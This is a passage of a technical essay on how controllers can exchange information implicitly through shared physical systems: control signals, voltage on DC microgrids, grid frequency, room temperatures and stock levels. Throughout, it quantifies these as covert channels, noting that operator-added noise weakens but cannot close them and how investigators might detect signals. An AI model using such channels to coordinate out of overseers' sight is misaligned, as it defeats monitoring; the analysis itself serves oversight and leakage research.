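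In the system where the leader could manage alone, the follower learned the target faster when the leader used a simple rule, starting with a strong signal and weakening it by 12% at each step, than when it used the optimised signal. But the simple rule performed worse overall, because the strong early signals disturbed the state.

The test conditions favoured signalling. Each component of the target had a variance of 5, while the disturbance had a variance of 0.1, so the follower had much to learn and there was little noise to interfere.

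The comparison also leaves out a leader that sends no signal and simply steers towards the true target. Its push would depend on the target, and the paper's equations show that a follower could estimate the target from that push. This would be a cue, because the leader would act the same way if nobody were watching. Chen and Gündüz excluded this version because it makes the mathematics much more complicated, and they say it is unclear which version would control the system better. In their simulations without signalling, the follower either does nothing or steers towards zero. The results therefore show that information passing through the system can replace a link, but not how much of the saving requires a deliberate signal.

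### How far the results depend on their assumptions

Both papers assume that the controllers know the system exactly, but small errors in this knowledge matter little. If the observer uses a value for A − BK that is off by δ, its subtraction leaves Bs + w + δx, where δx acts roughly like additional noise. In the example where A, B, F, G and Ψ all equal 1, an error of 0.1 in a true value of 0.38 adds only about 1% to the noise. An observer with a long record of the state could also estimate the correct value. Other equipment on the same system may cause more trouble, because any of its effects that the observer cannot predict become part of the disturbance.

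Clean measurements are a stronger assumption. When control effort carries no penalty and only the observer's gauge is noisy, the gauge's noise adds to the disturbance. If the noise and the disturbance have equal variance, a 10% rise in control cost yields 0.035 bit per step, or about 127 bits an hour, compared with 0.069 bit per step for a clean gauge. If the noise has nine times the variance of the disturbance, the rate falls to 26 bits an hour. The rate stays above zero at any finite noise level, so an operator who adds noise as a defence can weaken such a channel but cannot close it.

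The problem is much harder when both controllers have noisy measurements and the objective penalizes effort. Each controller has to estimate the state, and the errors in both estimates add to the noise in the channel. These errors persist from one step to the next, so the channel has memory. Chen and Gunduz could not find the capacity, but they found a lower bound, which is the best rate for rules that multiply the estimated state by a fixed number and add a random-looking signal. The best rule for control alone is generally no longer the best one to add a signal to, because the strength of the control rule now affects the noise in the channel.

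A lower bound guarantees that controllers can communicate at least that fast, but an operator who wants to limit leakage needs an upper bound. In Witsenhausen's problem, where the second controller also sees the state through noise, the best linear rule can do a thousand times worse than a nonlinear one at minimizing the control objective. Minimizing that objective differs from maximizing a communication rate, so the comparison does not prove that nonlinear signalling would far exceed Chen and Gunduz's bound. But it does make the bound a poor guide to the most that two controllers could send.

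Noisy measurements also remove the feedback that the leader relies on in the 2026 scheme. If the leader and follower read different values, the leader can no longer calculate the follower's estimate, so it does not know which error to send. Chen and Gündüz leave this case to future work.

Finally, the controllers must share a code before they start. Reaching the full capacity generally takes long blocks of steps, so a controller that needs an answer within a few seconds may get much less than the formula allows. The leader's scheme avoids long blocks, but its follower must know how likely each target is, how strong the signal will be at each step and when the signalling begins. In both papers, the researchers wrote the sender's and receiver's rules together. The formulas therefore apply to controllers prepared by a common designer or training run, and do not explain how other controllers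 could come to share a code.

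## Power converters that exchange data through a shared voltage

Engineers at Aalborg University in Denmark devised power talk, a method by which controllers with a common designer could exchange data through the equipment they regulate. The converters in a small electrical grid slightly change their own control settings, which alters a voltage that all of them measure. The engineers published the method as an ordinary communication tool, and Angjelichinoski (2017), in *Advanced Bus Signaling Methods for DC MicroGrids*, describes it as explicit communication over an implicit channel.

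A microgrid is a local network of generators, batteries and loads that can run by itself or connected to the main grid. Power talk is for microgrids that use direct current, as solar panels and batteries do. Each source feeds a shared line, called the bus, through a converter. The converter is an electronic device whose software controls its voltage and current.

### A fallback that needs no separate network

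Converters can keep a microgrid running on local measurements alone, but to run it cheaply they need to share information about their power sources, such as how much power a solar panel can currently supply. Each converter has this information only for its own source, so engineers normally connect the converters through a wireless network or power-line modems. Angjelichinoski argues in a thesis that such a network costs money to install and operate, and that it may not be reliable or secure enough for controlling a grid. It also makes the microgrid depend on a second system, although a microgrid should be able to run by itself.

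Power talk uses only the converters and the wires between them, so it is available whenever the bus is. Utilities send slow messages over alternating-current grids by disturbing the voltage, using systems such as TWACS and Turtle. In *Power Talk for Multibus DC MicroGrids*, Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and Popovski (2016) point out that those systems need extra hardware, whereas power talk needs only new converter software. In *Secure and Resilient Low-Rate Connectivity for Smart Energy Applications through Power Talk*, Stefanović, Angjelichinoski and colleagues (2017) propose using power talk either as a microgrid's main data link or as a fallback that carries status and alarm messages when a faster wireless network fails.

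### One volt on a 400-volt bus

The converters share the load through droop control, under which each one lowers its voltage as it supplies more current:

output voltage = voltage setting − droop resistance × current.

The droop resistance is a number in the software, not a physical resistor. If one of two identical converters starts to supply more than its share of the current, its voltage falls and the other takes over some of the load.

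Suppose converters A and B both have a setting of 400 V and a droop resistance of 0.5 ohm, and together feed a load of 40 ohms. Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues (2015), in *Power Talk*, give the voltage at which such a bus settles:

V = (V_A/R_A + V_B/R_B) / (1/R_A + 1/R_B + 1/R),

where V_A and V_B are the settings, R_A and R_B are the droop resistances, and R is the load. Here V is 1,600/4.025, or about 397.5 V. Each converter supplies about 5 amperes and has therefore lowered its voltage by 2.5 V.

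If A raises its setting by 1 V, the bus rises by about 0.5 V, which B can easily measure. Stefanović and colleagues put the typical random error of a single voltage reading at 0.01% to 0.1% of the rated voltage, which is at most 0.4 V on this bus. A converter that takes 10,000 readings a second and averages them over a hundredth of a second reduces this error to at most 0.04 V, less than a tenth of the change A caused.

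Load changes are a much bigger problem. Switching on a second 40-ohm appliance halves the load resistance and lowers the bus voltage by about 2.5 V.

| A's setting | Bus with a 40-ohm load | Bus with a 20-ohm load |
|---|---|---|
| 401 V, meaning 1 | 398.0 V | 395.6 V |
| 400 V, normal operation | 397.5 V | 395.1 V |
| 399 V, meaning 0 | 397.0 V | 394.6 V |

Even a 20% increase in demand would cancel A's 1 V change completely.

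Many microgrids also have a control loop, called secondary control, that returns the bus to its rated voltage after droop control has lowered it. According to *Secure and Robust Authentication for DC MicroGrids based on Power Talk Communication* (2016), this loop has to be off during power talk, so the bus voltage shifts with every change in the load. If the loop were left on, it would tend to correct A's deliberate voltage changes as well.

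### Separating a message from a change in load

In the first power talk paper, by Angjelichinoski and colleagues, A begins with a pilot, a short period on its normal settings. B stores the resulting voltage, 397.5 V in the example, as a threshold. A higher reading means 1 and a lower one means 0, so B doesn't need to know A's settings, the size of the load or the layout of the grid.

If the load then halves, every voltage in the right-hand column of the table is below the old threshold, and B decodes everything as 0. B cannot distinguish this from a real string of zeros, but A can detect the error because it measures the same bus and can apply B's rule to its own readings. (The leader in Chen and Gündüz's scheme relied on the same kind of feedback.) A then sends a new pilot, and B resets its threshold.

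A second scheme, Manchester coding, lets both converters detect the problem. A sends every bit as two symbols, high then low for 1, and low then high for 0. If both readings fall on the same side of the threshold, the load must have changed. Each bit takes twice as long to send, but in the researchers' calculations the scheme delivered substantially more information per bit during load changes, especially when the signals were small. The researchers assumed that the load changes at most once during a bit and that measurement noise is negligible.

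### Several converters on one bus

With more than two converters, each receiver has to work out which converter is sending. *Multiuser Communication through Power Talk in DC MicroGrids* (Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues, 2015) compares two arrangements. In the first, the converters take turns, each sending in its own time slots while the others run normally.

In the second method, all the converters send at once. Each converter knows its own bit but can measure only the sum of the others' bits. If B sends 1 and C sends 0, A measures the same voltage as when B sends 0 and C sends 1. The method resolves this ambiguity with an existing code that gives each converter its own pair of bit patterns, chosen so that only one combination of patterns can produce each possible series of sums. With six converters, each can then send a quarter of a bit per slot, compared with a sixth when they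 take turns.

Converters need more training to send at the same time than to take turns. During training, they send known symbols and record the resulting voltages and currents. If one slot is enough to learn each level, six converters need 12 slots of training to take turns and 72 to send at the same time. They have to repeat the training whenever the load changes, either on a fixed schedule or when a detector notices a jump in the voltage. Using the detector gave higher data rates than following a schedule, but the comparison left out false alarms and missed changes.

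The faster arrangement depends on how long the training takes. Suppose the slots last 10 milliseconds and the load changes every ten seconds on average. If we ignore a short pause after each load change, the paper's formula gives each of the six converters about 16 bits a second when they take turns and 23 when all send at once. If each level takes ten slots to learn reliably, the rates fall to 15 and 12, and taking turns is faster.

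### Choosing the symbols and limiting the disturbance

A converter can vary its voltage setting, its droop resistance or both, and each pair of values it uses is a symbol. Every symbol must keep the bus voltage and the converter's current within their limits at any load the grid is built to supply. The first paper found that changing the voltage setting caused fewer errors than changing the droop resistance for the same disturbance to the power supply.

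Changing the voltage setting and the droop resistance together can reduce the disturbance further, but may also hide the signal. If A uses 401 V and 0.7 ohm instead of 400 V and 0.5 ohm, the higher setting raises its voltage by 1 V, and the higher droop resistance lowers it by 1 V at 5 amperes. A supplies almost exactly 5 amperes to the 40-ohm load, so the bus voltage changes by less than 0.003 V and B measures practically no change. With a 20-ohm load, the same symbol lowers the bus voltage by 0.4 V, which B can detect.

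*Power Talk in DC Micro Grids* (Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and colleagues, 2015) describes how to avoid such blind spots by switching between three sets of symbols. Both converters use test symbols to estimate how the rest of the grid responds, then switch to the set with the fewest errors at the current load. In the paper's calculations, switching gave a lower average error rate than any single set.

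They considered sets of up to 16 symbols, which carry four bits each. More symbols in the same voltage range lie closer together, and noise confuses them more often. Applying the paper's error formula and its assumed noise of 0.1 V to the worked example, with A's settings between 399 and 401 V, gives these rates:

| Symbols | Bits per symbol | Share of symbols decoded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 1 in 10¹² |
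| 3 | 1.6 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6% |

The researchers note that real noise is usually lower, which would leave room for more symbols. These error rates are based on the assumption that both converters have the exact value of the load.

The papers also limit how far signalling may disturb the power supply, but they measure the disturbance differently. The study of symbol sets allows the power reaching the load to deviate by 0.4%, while the study of several senders sets average limits of 5% or 10% on each converter's output. The second limit is much stricter. When A raises its setting by 1 V in the example, the load receives only 0.25% more power, but A's output rises by about 20% and B's falls by about 20%. To stay within 10%, A could change its setting by only half a volt. A limit on load power alone would not prevent most of this shift between the converters.

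In the 2016 study of grids with several buses, each converter has its own power-deviation budget. Raising the droop resistances can strengthen the signal that reaches a distant bus, but it also shifts power between the converters, which uses part of the budget. The researchers calculated the channel's capacity with the same Gaussian formula as in the theory of signalling through control, and found that the best compromise increased it significantly. They assumed that the loads and line resistances were known.

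### Data rates in simulation and in hardware

The data rate depends mainly on how quickly the bus settles after a change. The first paper allows 1 to 100 milliseconds per symbol, or 10 to 1,000 symbols a second. In the simulations for the study of several senders, the bus settled within a millisecond, and the expected rate is 100 to 1,000 symbols a second. These figures are projections from the settling time. By the same study's calculations, detection is practically free of errors while the load stays constant. Since loads typically change only every several seconds or minutes, a converter can often send hundreds of symbols between changes.

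Even the slower rates are enough for some joint decisions. Stefanović and colleagues simulated six converters on a 48-volt bus that had to meet a known demand as cheaply as possible. The cheapest sources should run first, so each converter needs to know how much power the cheaper ones can supply. The converters took turns sending their capacities as four-bit numbers. At 5 milliseconds a bit, all six finished in 120 milliseconds, and they would repeat the exchange every 5 to 30 minutes.

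The total cost of generation was less than 1% higher than with a perfect, free data link. With fewer bits, the converters had only rough estimates of each other's capacities and shared the load badly. With more than five, the power used for signalling became the main cost. The voltage changes were signals in the same sense as pump A's ripple on the water main.

*Secondary DC Microgrid Control Through Talkative DC-DC Power Converters* (Jacobsen, Placzek and Langwasser, 2025) describes a hardware test of a related method at Kiel University, with two converters connected to a 48-volt line. A converter switches its current on and off thousands of times a second, which leaves a small ripple in the voltage. The researchers sent data by shifting the timing of this ripple, without changing the droop settings. One converter measured its own output current and sent it to the other as a whole number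 of amperes, at 1,000 bits a second. Each number took four bits and a marker bit, so the value could be updated 200 times a second.

Jacobsen and colleagues give no error rate for the link. They used the received data to correct the bus voltage only in simulation, where the correction removed the drop that droop control causes. Their experiment confirms that a real converter can send data through its ordinary switching. It doesn't test the claim that power talk needs no new hardware at the receiving end, because the test rig used a filter and a small transformer to pick out the ripple.

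### Fixed voltage bands and agreed codes

Power talk generalizes bus signalling, in which fixed ranges of voltage stand for actions. Patrao, Torán and colleagues, in *DC-Bus Signaling control laws for the operation of DC-microgrids*, call bus signalling a proven way to coordinate the devices in a microgrid. On a 400-volt bus, for example, engineers might program the batteries to charge above 399 V and discharge below 396 V, and less important loads to switch off below 392 V. *Control Hardware in the Loop Demonstration* (2019) describes a microgrid whose batteries supply power only when the voltage leaves a set band, which happens when the solar panels and main grid connection cannot meet demand.

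Changes in load interfere with power talk, but they provide useful information in bus signalling. When the load in the worked example halves, the bus falls to 395.1 V and the batteries start to discharge, as intended. This is a common response if the load alone caused the fall, but a response to a cue if a cloud passed over a solar panel and its converter supplied less power. No device has to send a message in either case, because the engineers have already decided what each voltage means. However, the devices can express only the few conditions that the engineers foresaw, whereas power talk can carry any data.

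Power talk still depends on a convention that its designers wrote. In the simulations, ordinary converters needed only new software to exchange data, but that software gave all of them the same time slots, training sequences and decoding rules. Training lets a receiver learn which voltages to expect on a particular grid, but the software has to specify when a slot begins, whose turn it is and that a higher voltage means 1.

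## Sending information through the frequency of a power grid

Power talk reaches only the converters on one small grid. On a large grid, voltage varies from place to place, so a change made in one town fades before it reaches the next. A change in frequency reaches much farther. Mains electricity alternates 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and the frequency at a socket in Lisbon is nearly the same as at one in Istanbul because both cities are on the same grid. Engineers in Denmark, Britain and Germany have worked openly on using frequency to broadcast messages.

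### Why the frequency is nearly the same everywhere

Most large generators contain heavy rotors, whose speed sets the grid's frequency. A rotor that gets slightly ahead of the others delivers more power, which slows it down, and one that falls behind delivers less and catches up. The power lines therefore act like springs between the rotors and keep them turning together. Engineers call a grid whose generators are locked together this way a synchronous grid.

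When customers draw more power than the generators are being driven to supply, the missing energy comes from the motion of the generators' rotors, which slow down. *Electromechanical Wave Green's Function Estimation from Ambient Electrical Grid Frequency Noise* (2011) describes such an imbalance as starting locally and then spreading as a wave. On the eastern US grid, large disturbances travel at about 500 miles a second, according to *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals* (2021), so one would cross a thousand miles in about two seconds. A device that averages its readings over several seconds can therefore treat the grid as having a single frequency.

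The swing equation gives the speed of the change. Douglass, Heussen and colleagues (2015), in *System Frequency as Information Carrier in AC Power Systems*, write it as

df/dt = (f₀ / 2H) × (ΔP_g − ΔP_l).

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, and ΔP_g and ΔP_l are the changes in the power driving the generators and in the load, both as fractions of the generators' rated power. H is the inertia constant, the energy stored in the rotors divided by that rated power, so if H is 5 seconds, the rotors store enough energy to supply rated power for 5 seconds. The factor of 2 arises because a rotor's energy grows with the square of its speed, so losing 1% of the energy lowers the speed by only about 0.5%.

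If load exceeds generation by 0.1% on a 50 Hz grid with H = 5 s, the frequency falls by 50/10 × 0.001, or 0.005 Hz per second. Without correction, it would be 0.05 Hz low after ten seconds. However, droop control on the generators starts to respond within seconds, and secondary control then returns the frequency to normal, as they do for voltage on a microgrid. Both also counteract the frequency change caused by a deliberate change in load.

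### How much load a message needs

Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, rearrange the swing equation for a load that rises and falls regularly. To move the frequency by an amount a either side of normal, with one full swing every T seconds, the load has to vary either side of its average by

P = 4πEa / (f₀T),

where E is the energy stored in the rotors. The table applies this to two imaginary 50 Hz grids, both with H = 5 s. The larger has 40 gigawatts of generators running, a round figure for a grid of about Britain's size. The target is a swing of 0.001 Hz either side of normal.

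| Time for one full swing | Load variation on a 40 GW grid | Load variation on a 100 MW grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 25 MW | 63 kW |
| 10 seconds | 5 MW | 13 kW |
| 60 seconds | 0.8 MW | 2 kW |

Slow swings need less load because each imbalance has longer to build up. But the formula leaves out the generators' controls, which have more time to oppose a one-minute swing than a two-second one, so the bottom row is probably too low. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that resonances in hydroelectric turbines may amplify slow swings, which would reduce the load needed.

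Heavier rotors shrink the noise along with the signal, because other customers' loads affect the frequency according to the same equation. Inertia therefore affects the signal-to-noise ratio less than the table might suggest, and mainly determines how precise the receiver's meter has to be. How long the receiver has to listen depends on the size of the sender's load relative to the random changes in everyone else's.

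### Recovering a weak pattern by averaging

A receiver can detect a signal much weaker than the noise if it has the sender's pattern. Suppose the sender moves the frequency up and down by 0.001 Hz in that pattern, while the random variation in each reading is typically 0.02 Hz. The receiver reverses the sign of its readings wherever the pattern is low, then averages them all. The signal now adds 0.001 Hz to every reading, so it also adds 0.001 Hz to the average. The noise partly cancels because it is positive about as often as negative, and the typical error in the average of N independent readings is 0.02/√N Hz. After 10,000 readings, the typical error is 0.0002 Hz, a fifth of the signal.

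This takes time, and a signal with half the amplitude needs four times as many readings. Shannon's formula leads to the same result, because at a low signal-to-noise ratio, capacity is nearly proportional to the signal's power, which is proportional to the square of its amplitude.

The readings also have to be independent. On the Danish island of Christiansø, where Douglass and colleagues recorded the frequency for four months, averaging over five minutes lowered its standard deviation only from 0.062 to 0.050 Hz. With 300 independent readings, it would have fallen below 0.004 Hz. Much of the variation was evidently slow drift that lasts longer than five minutes, so averaging didn't remove it. A pattern that alternates quickly between high and low cancels most of this drift, much as Manchester coding helped power talk cope with changes in load.

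Batteries seem to have been accidentally producing a regular pattern in grid frequency. Hartmann and colleagues cut frequency records into one-minute pieces and averaged the pieces within each hour. They found a ripple with a period of exactly one minute in nine grids around the world. In the Nordic grid, the ripple regularly exceeds 0.01 Hz.

To find the source, the researchers measured the power drawn by buildings on their campus at Jülich in Germany. The one-minute component appeared only at transformers that served uninterruptible power supplies, the same kind of battery equipment that disconnected the data centres in Virginia. In one building, they measured the battery directly and found that it drew a brief pulse of current every minute, which the manufacturer confirmed was a self-test. In two other buildings, the peaks stayed fixed just after the start of each minute for more than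 three months, as they would if the equipment followed an accurate clock. Measurements from Mallorca also fit this explanation, since its grid showed no such ripple in 2019 but had one in 2025, after companies had installed large batteries there.

The evidence does not exclude other causes. A smart oven on the campus also drew power in one-minute peaks, and the researchers could not measure every device on nine grids. If batteries are the main source, the ripple comes from their common response to a shared clock, not from communication between them. The ripple is still relevant to signalling because it suggests that many small loads on the same schedule can move the frequency of a continental grid without a single large transmitter.

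The frequency ripple has grown substantially in Britain, but Hartmann and colleagues used published inertia data to calculate the power swing behind it and found no significant increase in that swing. The same swing now moves the frequency further because fewer heavy rotors are running.

### Changing the setting of a generator

Douglass and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, proposed sending information by changing a generator's frequency setting. A refrigerator or a battery could receive it by timing the voltage as it passes through zero. For example, an operator could use the frequency to represent the current price of electricity, and appliances that can wait would run when the price was low.

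Each setting the operator chooses must leave enough room that the largest expected fault won't push the frequency to a level where protective equipment disconnects generators. The frequency also mustn't change too fast. Proposed European rules required generators to stay connected at rates of change below 2 Hz per second, and a signalling scheme could use only the part of that allowance that a fault wouldn't use.

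Large grids have little room to vary their frequency within these limits. Operators in continental Europe occasionally change the frequency setting to 49.99 or 50.01 Hz, for up to a day, to correct clocks that keep time by counting mains cycles. If they used those two settings and the normal 50 Hz to send data, choosing one setting each day would send 1.6 bits per day.

Small island grids are allowed wider frequency variations. Christiansø has about 100 permanent residents and four diesel generators, and the European standard allows a grid like this to range from 49 to 51 Hz for 95% of the week. From the island's records, the researchers calculated that it could use seven frequency settings, 0.275 Hz apart, with about a one-in-10,000 chance that a receiver reads the wrong one. Each setting has to last five minutes so that the receiver's filter can settle, which allows 12 symbols an hour.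 The scheme moves only between neighbouring settings, so each symbol is up, down or no change, and it can carry at most about 19 bits an hour. A second scheme, for arbitrary data, spaces the settings 0.45 Hz apart and carries 12 bits an hour. The researchers calculated these rates without changing the island's generator settings to send a message.

In the first scheme, a low frequency has to mean "use less power" because an overload lowers the grid's frequency even when no one is sending a signal. If it meant the opposite, an ordinary shortage would make appliances switch on and worsen the shortage. The second scheme avoids this restriction because its receivers decode a series of bits before they act.

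An inverter, an electronic device that turns direct current into alternating current, can change a grid's frequency much faster than a diesel generator can. When it supplies a grid by itself, its software sets the frequency without having to speed up or slow down a rotor. The Danish researchers tested a battery-fed inverter rated at 20 kilovolt-amperes (about 20 kW), which moved from 51 to 49 Hz in 0.9 seconds. Its frequency varied by only 0.0035 Hz when the setting was constant, far less than on Christiansø, so the frequencies used to send information could be much closer together.

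They calculated a rate of 16.6 bits per second from these measurements. Two settings 0.028 Hz apart would represent 0 and 1. For each bit, changing the frequency would take 20 milliseconds and reading it would take 40. The inverter had no load during the test, and the researchers sent no message. The calculated rate also depends on a step of 0.028 Hz happening as fast as the 0.2 Hz step they measured, at 1.4 Hz per second. For a step of 0.02 Hz, they could confirm only 0.2 Hz per second with their instruments. At that speed each bit would take 180 milliseconds, and the rate would be 5.6 bits per second, still more than a thousand times the rate on the diesel island.

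Simpler signals of this kind are already in commercial use. On some isolated microgrids, the battery's inverter raises the frequency when the battery is full, and the solar panels' inverters respond by reducing their output.

### Three megawatts of heaters in Britain

The British trial changed the load instead of the generators. Reactive Technologies ran it from April 2014 to March 2016 with National Grid, the transmission system operator, and the energy company SSE. The Energy Networks Association's *Project Samuel* lists spending of £620,400.

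*National Grid accurately measures system inertia in ‘world first’*, published by Utility Week, reports that the transmitters were five 600 kW electric heating elements. Reactive varied their power consumption in a coded pattern, which 30 frequency monitors around the country detected. SSE (2016) reports 28 receivers and describes the transmitters as truck-sized. In Engineer Live's *UK firm achieves a world first in smart grid innovation*, National Grid's director of UK system operation stressed that the data had travelled long distances and passed through transformers.

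Together the five heaters drew 3 MW, less than 0.01% of the 40 GW in our example grid. Switching them all on at once would lower that grid's frequency by about 0.0004 Hz per second until the generators' controls responded.

The trial is the best evidence that a message can cross a national grid this way, because it used a real transmitter on a working grid with its ordinary noise. It is weaker evidence about speed, because neither Utility Week nor Engineer Live gives a data rate or an error rate. The trial therefore can't be compared directly with the Danish calculations.

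Reactive had intended to put receivers in the plugs of freezers, water heaters and air conditioners so that these could switch off when the grid was short of power. National Grid and Reactive soon reused the heaters to measure the grid's inertia, which can be calculated with the swing equation if the size of a load change is known and monitors record how fast the frequency changes. They had also hoped to measure inertia region by region, but gave up because the heaters were not powerful enough.

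The company has since built a business on measurement. Energy Connects' *Reactive Technologies and National Grid ESO launch world-first grid technology* reports that in 2021 it launched a service for National Grid that used a very large ultracapacitor, a device that stores and releases electricity quickly. Reactive Technologies' *Data / Power*, a brochure for a 2025 trade fair, says the company measures the inertia and strength of grids.

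### A reset broadcast for smart meters

Götte, Katzir and Scheuermann (2022), in *Ripples in the Pond*, propose an emergency broadcast for when someone has taken control of large numbers of smart meters or other networked appliances. The utility would vary a large load in a coded pattern. Each device would recognise the code, turn off its network connections and reset its control functions.

The utility could send the same command over the internet or a mobile network, but either might have failed in such an emergency. Signaling through the grid's frequency requires no other network, and devices can read the frequency as soon as their power returns. The command can also be very short because the device already stores the instructions for what to do next. It consists mainly of a code to prove that the utility sent it.

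In the tests, each symbol lasted 31 seconds and carried roughly four bits, or one bit about every 7.5 seconds. A complete trigger took about 15 minutes, long enough to send about 120 bits at that rate.

The researchers first ran simulations based on measurements of real grid frequency. They then fed simulated mains voltage to a smart meter fitted with a prototype receiver, which ran on an inexpensive microcontroller. The experiment supports the claim that a cheap device can decode the signal, but it didn't test a transmitter or a live grid, where other equipment might react to the modulation. The British heaters are the closest thing to a test of the transmitting side.

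### Faster signalling on local wires

Utilities were sending messages over their wires long before these projects, but edie's *An energy first as UK successfully transmits data via national electricity grid* notes that their systems stayed within homes and local networks.

In ripple control, the utility adds a tone of a few hundred hertz to the 50 or 60 Hz supply. Receivers at customers' premises detect particular sequences of tones and switch equipment such as water heaters or street lights on or off. The tones travel about 50 km and carry around ten symbols a second.

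TWACS, which utilities use to read meters remotely, sends data by briefly distorting the voltage wave rather than changing the grid's frequency. A transmitter draws pulses of current from one feeder, the line that serves a group of customers, which slightly shifts when the voltage crosses zero. TWACS can encode up to two bits per cycle, or 100 bits per second at 50 Hz.

Both methods work without changing the generators' speed, so they need far less power than changing the grid's frequency does. They have a shorter reach because ripple control's higher-frequency tones weaken more with distance, and TWACS works on only one feeder at a time.

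| Method | Reach | Rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWACS | One feeder | Up to 100 bits per second | Commercial system |
| Ripple control | About 50 km | About 10 symbols per second | Typical of systems in use |
| Inverter setting | A small grid fed by inverters | 5.6 to 16.6 bits per second | Calculated from a laboratory test |
| Smart-meter reset | A whole synchronous grid | 0.13 bit per second | Simulated mains voltage |
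| Diesel generator setting | A small island | 0.003 bit per second | Calculated from frequency records |

The reset system sends data about 40 times as fast as the scheme for the diesel island, although its designers meant it for a much larger grid. The difference probably comes from how the two systems encode messages. On the diesel island, a receiver has to estimate the average frequency, which drifts. The smart meter checks for a known pattern instead, which removes most of the effect of drift. We therefore can't reliably predict a grid's data rate from its size without also knowing how the sender and receiver encode their messages.

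### Who can send and who can listen

A cheap microcontroller can measure the grid's frequency from any socket, and the devices that help balance the grid have to measure it anyway. Sending a signal through the frequency of a large grid takes megawatts of power, so information flows mainly from a few large senders to many small receivers.

Averaging doesn't remove this imbalance. A 2 kW kettle draws 1/1,500 as much power as the heaters in the British trial, so its signal would have to be averaged for 1,500², or about two million, times as long. If the heaters could send a bit in ten seconds, the kettle would need about 260 days. A group of household devices could all receive the same instruction through the frequency of a national grid, but a single device could not send a reply that way in a practical amount of time.

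Some individual customers use enough power to send a signal this way. When data-centre load points in Virginia disconnected in July 2024, the largest lost 85 MW, 28 times the total power of the British heaters. A controller able to vary that much load could in principle produce a detectable pattern, although the grid that serves Virginia is several times the size of Britain's and has more random variation. The receiving controllers would also need to use the same code as the sender. Sending a signal on a small inverter-fed grid takes much less power, so the controller of one ordinary battery can do it.

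A sender cannot choose who receives its signal, because any change strong enough for one distant controller to read is also present at every other socket on the grid. Multiple senders have to take turns or use different patterns, as in power talk. Grid operators and researchers continuously record the frequency at many sites. Hartmann and colleagues used records going back to 2012 to find the one-minute ripple years after the batteries had produced it. An investigator could search such archives for a deliberate signal, though a single frequency record gives little indication of which machine produced the signal.

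## Room temperatures and stock levels as slow channels

Controllers that share a room's temperature or a warehouse's stock influence each other far more slowly than controllers that share a power grid. A change in load moves a grid's frequency within seconds, while a room takes hours to warm up and a warehouse may wait weeks for a delivery. This slowness limits how much information could pass between the controllers in a day. It also keeps each change visible for longer, so a controller that takes a reading every 15 minutes, or once a week, can still detect it.

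### How a room weakens fast changes

Suppose two adjoining offices, A and B, each have their own thermostat and heater. A simple model treats each room as a single store of heat that leaks through its walls. The temperature T of room B then follows

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + (T_A − T)/R_A + Q.

Here C is the energy needed to warm the room by one degree, and Q is the power of B's heater. T_out and T_A are the temperatures outdoors and in room A, and R and R_A measure how well the outer wall and the shared wall resist the flow of heat.

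The room's time constant is τ = C/(1/R + 1/R_A). After a lasting change in heating, the temperature covers 63% of the distance to its new level in one time constant. If the heating instead rises and falls regularly, with one full cycle every P hours, the air temperature swings by only

1/√(1 + (2πτ/P)²)

of what a very slow cycle of the same power would produce. A signal from A to B goes through this weakening twice, because A's heater has to warm A's air before A's air can warm B's. The table assumes a time constant of two hours in both rooms and little heat flowing back from B to A.

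| Length of heating cycle | Swing in A's air, as a share of a very slow cycle | Swing in B's air, as a share of a very slow cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 9% |
| 12 hours | 69% | 48% |
| 24 hours | 89% | 78% |

If a very slow cycle moves B's air by 0.5°C either way, a 12-hour cycle moves it by 0.24°C and an hourly one by 0.003°C. A thermostat that reads in tenths of a degree could detect the 12-hour cycle but not the hourly one. At one bit per cycle, the 12-hour cycle carries two bits a day. Security research on using heat to send data between isolated computers has reported rates of a few bits an hour.

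Distance makes this worse. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) models a building in which each zone's next temperature depends on the zone itself and its immediate neighbours, so a temperature change can reach a distant room only by changing the temperature of every room in between. An hourly cycle that crosses two walls arrives at 0.05% of the strength it would have if it were slow.

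B's thermostat also weakens the temperature signal. When heat arrives from A, the thermostat reduces B's own heating, so the temperature hardly changes. B's controller could still detect A's influence from this reduction in heating, so an investigator would have to record heater power as well as temperature.

The two-hour time constant is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a 40-zone building in which an isolated zone has a time constant of 200 seconds. With that value, an hourly cycle keeps 94% of its strength. In a real room, the air warms quickly and the walls warm slowly, so no single time constant describes the room well.

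### Zone controllers that account for their neighbours

Engineers who give each zone its own controller must decide how to handle heat from neighboring zones. *HVAC Energy Cost Optimization for a Multi-zone Building via a Decentralized Approach* (2019) reports that most earlier designs ignored this heat, which can raise energy costs. Others treated it as an outside disturbance, measured with sensors or estimated from data before each planning period. The performance lost to separate control depends on how strongly the zones interact. *Optimal partitioning of multi-thermal zone buildings for decentralized control* (2020) estimates that strength by simulating a building with random temperature targets across different seasons and times of day.

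In *One Agent per Zone*, Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the controllers learn while they run. They put 15 controllers in a simulated office building and did not let them exchange messages. The zones on a floor share a fan and a cooling coil, so one zone's demand for cooling affects the others even if no heat passes through the walls. Each controller learns how its own zone responds and attributes what it can't explain to a hidden disturbance. It also uses the other floors' metered power to measure how busy the system is.

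All 15 controllers ran on one Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. In 95% of cases they went from measurement to action within 442 milliseconds, about a two-thousandth of the 15-minute control step. The building and the length of the step therefore limit how fast such controllers can influence one another, while computing speed hardly does.

Information probably travels faster through the power meters than through the walls. A floor's electricity use can change within one step, while its effect on a neighbour's air temperature may take hours. In this design, a controller can get cues about what the others are doing from both the meter reading and its estimate of the hidden disturbance. The estimate gives little detail, though, because heat from sunlight or a crowded meeting room can look much like heat from the next zone.

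### Reading customer demand from orders

Stocks of goods change even more slowly than temperatures, but warehouse staff can count them exactly. When a shop orders from a wholesaler, it draws down the wholesaler's stock. The wholesaler learns something about the shop's sales from the order, and the shop learns something about the wholesaler's stock if the delivery is short or late. An order is a number that one firm sends to another, so "no communication" in this research means that firms exchange only orders and goods.

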